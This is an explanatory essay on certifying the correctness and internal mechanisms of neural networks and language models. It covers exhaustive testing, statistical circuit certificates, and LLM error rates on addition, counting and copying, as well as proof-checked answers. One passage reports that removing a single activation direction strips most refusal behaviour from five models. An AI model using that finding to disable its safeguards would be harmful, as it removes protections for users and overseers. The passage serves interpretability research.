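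Some networks largely avoid the problem. In the 100-bit parity network, all the weights and activations are whole numbers, and no partial sum exceeds about 1.4 million in size. Standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic represents all whole numbers up to 16,777,216 exactly, so the network gives the same answer in any order of calculation. Binarised networks have a similar advantage because their units only count matches, which give the same total in any order. However, a proof about a full-precision network doesn't apply to a compressed copy, because rounding the weights can change the answers.

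Exhaustive evaluation tests the actual program, including its rounding, but only on the hardware and software used for the test. Another setup may do the additions in a different order and round differently. Proofs also depend on the solver having no bugs. Katz and colleagues suggested that solvers should produce proofs that a separate program can check, and Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) develop certified reasoning for binarised networks.

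### Certificates about how a network computes

Knowing that a network is always right does not reveal how it gets its answers. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to compute running parity on six-bit strings. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, which is easy to check because there are only 64 such strings, but they differed in how many hidden units they used to store the parity.

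To find these units, He and colleagues ran each network on two three-bit beginnings, copied the values of some hidden units from the second run into the first, and then continued the first run with three more bits. Suppose the first beginning is 100, the second is 110 and the ending is 010. The first run would normally give 0, because 100010 has two ones. If the copied units carry the parity, it should instead give 1, because 110010 has three ones. He and colleagues tried every set of units on all 512 combinations of two beginnings and an ending. They defined the circuit size as the smallest number of units for which this worked more than 90% of the time. Ten networks had a circuit size of two, nineteen had a size of three and one had a size of four.

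In larger networks they can't try every combination, so they draw interventions at random and stop when the evidence is strong enough. A certificate of this kind is a rule that asserts a claim about the mechanism, with a probability of at most α of asserting it if it is false. Its cost depends on D, the average evidence that each intervention gives against the closest mechanism for which the claim would be false. Any such certificate that is sure to assert a true claim needs on average at least

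ln(1/α) / D

interventions. With α at 5% and D at 0.01, that is about 300. If D is zero, no amount of data is enough. He and colleagues give an example of this, a recurrent network and a simple chain of units that respond to inputs in exactly the same way after two steps. Observing only that response can never distinguish them, but recording one internal unit as well gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

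A claim that is only just true takes many tests to certify, because the number of tests grows with the inverse square of the gap between the success rate and the threshold. The type of claim also matters. Showing that some set of three components is enough requires finding one such set, while showing that no pair is enough requires ruling out every pair. Simply estimating success rates from a sample is unreliable. In tests on small language models, this approach accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

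He and colleagues also tested 223 claims about circuits in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and certified 220 of them. Each claim took at most about 45,000 interventions. Three models from the same family recalled countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but one needed two attention heads to carry the answer and the others needed three. These models have far too many possible prompts to enumerate, so even a tester who has all the weights must rely on samples.

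A certificate about mechanism guarantees less about behaviour than a combinatorial certificate. It has an error probability, tolerates some failed interventions, and does not cover whether the answers are correct. For example, He and colleagues certified in five models that refusing harmful requests depends on a single direction in the model's activations. Removing this direction reduced the refusal rate from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. Even with this direction intact, the models failed to refuse between 9% and 35% of the harmful requests.

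## What carries over to deployed language models

A combinatorial certificate requires a finite and clearly stated set of inputs, one correct answer for each, a known class of functions small enough to have a short certificate, and a model that always gives the same answer to the same input and doesn't change after testing. Researchers can meet most of these conditions when they train a small network on bits. Deployed language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, take requests in ordinary language, and even a request to add two numbers breaks several of the conditions.

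### Checking the five conditions on addition

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several other models "What is A + B? Write just the answer." With this one prompt and two 20-digit numbers, the set of inputs is finite and easy to state, with 8.1 × 10^39 pairs. But users phrase the request in many ways or include the numbers in an invoice, and nobody can list every text that amounts to a request for a sum.

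The wording of a prompt affects the test result. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) tested multiplication with five prompts that all asked for just the number. The open model Qwen2.5-14B made its first mistake when the larger factor reached 27 to 44, depending on the prompt. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) also reports that scores on isolated number tasks do not reliably predict scores on tasks where the numbers appear inside a passage of text.

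Every pair of numbers has one correct sum, but a language model returns text, so the tester needs a rule for extracting a number from it. Bie and colleagues delete commas and take the run of digits closest to the right answer. If the correct sum is 1234, their rule marks "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" as correct and "1 234" as wrong. The request can also be ambiguous. A German user who writes "1.250 + 3" probably means 1,250 + 3, which is 1,253, not 4.25.

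The class assumption is the hardest condition to meet. If a model added in columns from right to left, used the same rule in every column, and remembered only whether there was a carry from the previous column, 200 sums would certify it for numbers of any length. The tester would try p + q for every pair of digits p and q, then p5 + q5 for every pair, where p5 means the digit p followed by a 5. The first 100 sums test the rule without an incoming carry, and the second 100 test it with one, because adding the two 5s produces a carry. The leading digit of each answer shows whether the model passed a carry on. This is the W-method for a machine with two states, "carry" and "no carry".

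A model that used one rule in every column and passed the 200 tests would add correctly at every length, but current models don't seem to add this way. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 is more accurate when the length of the numbers is a multiple of three, probably because the software that prepares its input groups digits in threes. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives a formula that predicts accuracy from the length of the numbers. The formula works for two models but fails for Gemini Pro unless the prompt spells out a digit-by-digit method. The proposed explanation is that Gemini Pro otherwise switches methods as the numbers get longer. If so, tests at one length reveal little about accuracy at the next.

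If the model's method is unknown, the tester has to allow for every function the architecture can compute. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis proved that, for idealised transformers with slight spare capacity, certification can then require testing every input. If the vendor keeps the weights secret, outsiders cannot use certification methods that depend on them.

Language models also usually pick each word at random from a list of likely ones. Developers can often turn this off with a setting called temperature, but some vendors don't offer it. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked models to count identical items and measured the length at which each stopped being mostly right. For nine models without a temperature setting, this length varied between repeated tests, with a standard deviation of 0.7% to 6%. Near that length, a model can answer the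 same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, so one correct answer no longer guarantees that the model will always get that question right. If a model gets a particular sum wrong one time in a thousand, a single test of that sum will almost certainly miss the problem.

Finally, vendors replace their models, and a certificate for the old version doesn't cover the new one. Sato tested a December 2025 version of GPT-5.2, so the results apply only to people who use that version with the same prompt. The computer must also do its arithmetic in the same order. When Sato reordered the calculations to speed up tests on open models, results differed in fewer than 1% of cases.

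A tester can get close to meeting all five conditions by shrinking the task. Sato fixes the model version and the prompt, then runs every instance of a problem in order of size until the first error. The "zero-error horizon" is the largest size up to which every answer is correct. Running every input removes the need for a class assumption, although the definition still assumes deterministic output. GPT-5.2 got all 15,876 products up to 126 × 126 right, then answered 10,314 instead of 10,414 for 127 × 82.

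It did far worse on parity. It was right on all strings of up to four bits, but it answered that 11000 contains an odd number of ones. If it also answers correctly on 10000 and 01000, the three answers together would prove that its function on five-bit strings is not any parity function. The prompts left little room for intermediate steps, and newer models may do better. Exhaustive testing soon becomes impractical as strings get longer.

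### How often models fail on simple tasks

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) generated problems that become more tedious without needing any new idea. Three of the researchers, including György, also helped make the case for exact learning. The table gives scores for OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which both reason at length before answering.

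| Task | Setting | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose which of four assignments makes a formula true | Formula 4 levels deep | 100% | 100% |
| | Formula 12 levels deep | 35% | 35% |
| Count words in a paragraph | 1 word, at least 50 words of text | 100% | 95% |
| | 6 words, at least 150 words of text | 95% | 35% |
| Plan a trip on a map of 20 cities | Visit 5 cities | 100% | 55% |
| | Visit 8 cities | 75% | 5% |

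Guessing would score 25% on the first task, so both models were close to chance on formulas with 12 levels. The counting and travel scores overstate how reliably the models solved those problems, because Malek and colleagues gave each model five attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any succeeded. Each setting had only 20 problems.

Even a perfect score on so few problems is weak evidence of a low error rate. A model with error rate p passes N independent random tests with probability (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. A tester who sees no errors in N tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/N. For 20 problems this limit is 15%, or 13.9% when calculated exactly. To claim an error rate below one in a million with the same confidence, the tester needs about three million correct answers in a row.

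As with other random tests, the bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, and only if nobody has adjusted the model in response to the results. The tests may also include almost none of the hard cases. For example, in the sum 99999999999999999999 + 1, a carry passes through all twenty columns. Fewer than one in 10^19 random pairs of 20-digit numbers produce a carry that starts in the ones column and passes through the other nineteen. A model could fail on every such pair and still have an error rate far too low for a random test to detect.

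Models make errors in addition, so the question of zero errors rarely arises there. In *AI-rithmetic* (February 2026), Bie and colleagues gave each model 10,000 random sums, 100 at each length from 1 to 100 digits. The accuracy of every model that did not run code fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most made noticeable errors by 20 digits. The models tested are now at least a generation old. Accuracy also depends on the amount of reasoning. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got the first 15 significant digits of a sum right 98.4% of the time with maximal reasoning and 76.6% with minimal.

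Bie and colleagues traced most addition errors to two causes. In a misalignment error, the model shifts one number by a few places before adding. In a close carry error, it carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when a column adds up to 10. These two causes explain 62.9% of GPT-5's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

Close carry errors seem to occur independently, each with some small probability p. About 19% of columns in a random sum add up to 9 or 10, so a 100-digit sum has about 19 chances for such an error. If p is 1%, the model makes none of these errors about 83% of the time. If the errors are random, and would fall in different places when the model repeats the same sum, there is no fixed set of faulty inputs for a certificate's tests to detect.

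Newer models still fail at counting. Dai and Fan tested 205 models, including Claude Fable 5, on strings of identical items. Every model whose limit they could determine eventually lost count, at a median of 50 items and at most 627. Across 77 models that can answer with or without reasoning first, reasoning did not change the median limit, although it used a median of 224 times as many tokens. These limits mark where a model stops being right most of the time, so they overstate how far it counts without error. In 284 of 296 measurements, the first wrong answer was an isolated slip before that point. Changing the symbol between items from a comma to a section sign cut one model's limit from 89 items to 19.

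Organising the work differently can produce very long error-free runs. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a perfect solution of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The method uses a separate model call for each move, discards suspicious-looking responses, and repeats each question until one answer leads by k votes.

If each vote is independently right 99% of the time and all wrong votes name the same wrong move, that move wins with probability about (1/99)^k. The chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error is then about 34% with k = 3 and about 99% with k = 4. But voting only removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next. If a model usually gives the same wrong answer to a question, more votes make that answer more likely to win. Self-correction for parities avoids this by asking about different, random inputs,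 but it depends on an algebraic rule that most tasks lack.

### Certifying the answer instead of the model

If nobody can certify the model, a user can still check each answer. For addition, the simplest way is to have the model pass the numbers to a calculator or a short program. Developers can prove a program correct for all inputs, but the model still has to call it, copy the numbers in and copy the result out. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more accurate when it could run code, and the errors Bie and colleagues still observed occurred when it didn't use the tool or miscopied the result.

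Language models do not copy long text reliably. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to reproduce strings well within the length they can read, with 50 strings for each range of lengths. Accuracy fell as the strings got longer, often to well below 50%. Wen and colleagues deliberately chose strings with many repeated parts. They argue that models partly find their place by looking for text similar to what they have just written, which fails when several places look alike. Models also make mistakes when copying ordinary text. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) cites a test in which the best frontier model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reproduced passages from contracts exactly only 56% of the time. Two 20-digit numbers are much easier to copy than these strings or passages, but a long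 table of similar figures may not be.

For some tasks, an answer can come with a proof that is easier to check than the answer is to find. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained a transformer to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer to a simple verifier. For 1,071 and 462, for example, the answer is 21, and the proof can be the pair of numbers −3 and 7:

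1,071 × (−3) + 462 × 7 = 21

The verifier checks this equation and checks that 21 divides both numbers. Any common divisor must divide the left side, so it must also divide 21 and can't be larger than 21.

By definition, such a model only has to produce a correct answer and a convincing proof with high probability on random inputs. The verifier must reject wrong answers on every input, whatever the model does, although a verifier that uses randomness may fail with a small probability. The user can therefore rely on the answers the verifier accepts without having to trust the model, but the model may not produce an acceptable proof for the input the user cares about.

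The proof assistant Lean extends this approach to general mathematics by checking every step of a proof written in a formal language. A model may find a proof by any method, including guessing, because Lean rejects any proof with a step that doesn't follow. Software developers can similarly state what a program should do and have a checker confirm a proof that it does so on all inputs. This guarantee covers only formal proofs, so people still have to check any informal ones the model writes.

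A formal proof also guarantees only the formal statement. Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts a list, and the model writes the specification "the output is in increasing order". A program that always returns an empty list meets it, so the specification also has to require the output to contain the same items as the input. Similarly, if a model translates the German user's request as 1.25 + 3, a checker will confirm that 4.25 is correct.

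Someone therefore has to check that the formal statement matches what the user meant, and no formal checker can do this, because the user's request is in ordinary language. Models often get the translation wrong. György and colleagues cite a 2025 system that translates mathematical problems into formal statements with 76% accuracy on problems like those it was trained on and 46% on others. More recent systems may be better, but a higher percentage is still an average over some set of problems and has the same limits as any other test score.

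### Whether developers should aim for exactness

György and colleagues argue that developers should aim for exactness on deductive tasks even when they can't verify that they have reached it. Conventional software shows that flawless deduction is possible, and a developer who aims for it doesn't have to decide which failures are acceptable. The researchers accept that verification is very hard, but they think finding a training method that produces exact models is a separate problem from proving that a particular model is exact, and that progress on training is worthwhile even without such a proof. They also suggest designing models that are easier to certify.

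Developers currently test a model on many benchmarks, add training data where it does badly, and repeat. This process has produced models that can do things few people expected ten years ago. György and colleagues concede that it might eventually produce exact models by accident, or models whose remaining mistakes don't matter in practice. But they argue that as people let models act with less supervision, even a very unlikely mistake becomes unacceptable if it could be catastrophic. They also think that naming the real goal would speed up progress, even if developers keep improving their models gradually.

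The evidence on steady improvement is mixed. Malek and colleagues found that newer models generally did better, but that every model still failed once the problems were long enough. Dai and Fan found that the median counting limit rose only 1.6-fold across release years, while the amount of text that models can read grew about 80-fold. Bie and colleagues doubt that fixing individual weaknesses as people find them will lead to reliable general-purpose systems. None of this proves that the approach will fail, and for many uses a model that errs once in ten thousand answers is good enough.

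The risk of catastrophic mistakes is a stronger reason to check important answers than to change how developers train models. If a single error could be disastrous, the user needs some assurance about that particular answer, such as a checked proof or a result from a calculator outside the model. A developer's unverified aim of exactness doesn't provide it, although a more exact model would fail such checks less often.

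Others would leave the guarantee to symbolic components, such as proof checkers and search programs that follow fixed rules. György and colleagues agree that this works when the input is already formal, as in chess. The learned part only guides the search, so its mistakes can waste time but can't make the system accept a false result. But they object that handling requests in ordinary language still requires a learned translator, which must be flawless. They add that a formal language designed by people may limit what the system can do, and that examples for training a translator are scarce outside mathematics.

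These objections show that symbolic components can't guarantee the whole process, but using them still has an advantage. A model that adds two numbers itself has to get every column right, while one that translates the request for a calculator only has to identify the two numbers and the operation. It can also show the user the line "1250 + 3" before the calculator runs, which the user can check at a glance. For a long contract or a set of tax rules, though, the formal version may be as hard to check as the original, and a translation error could easily go unnoticed.
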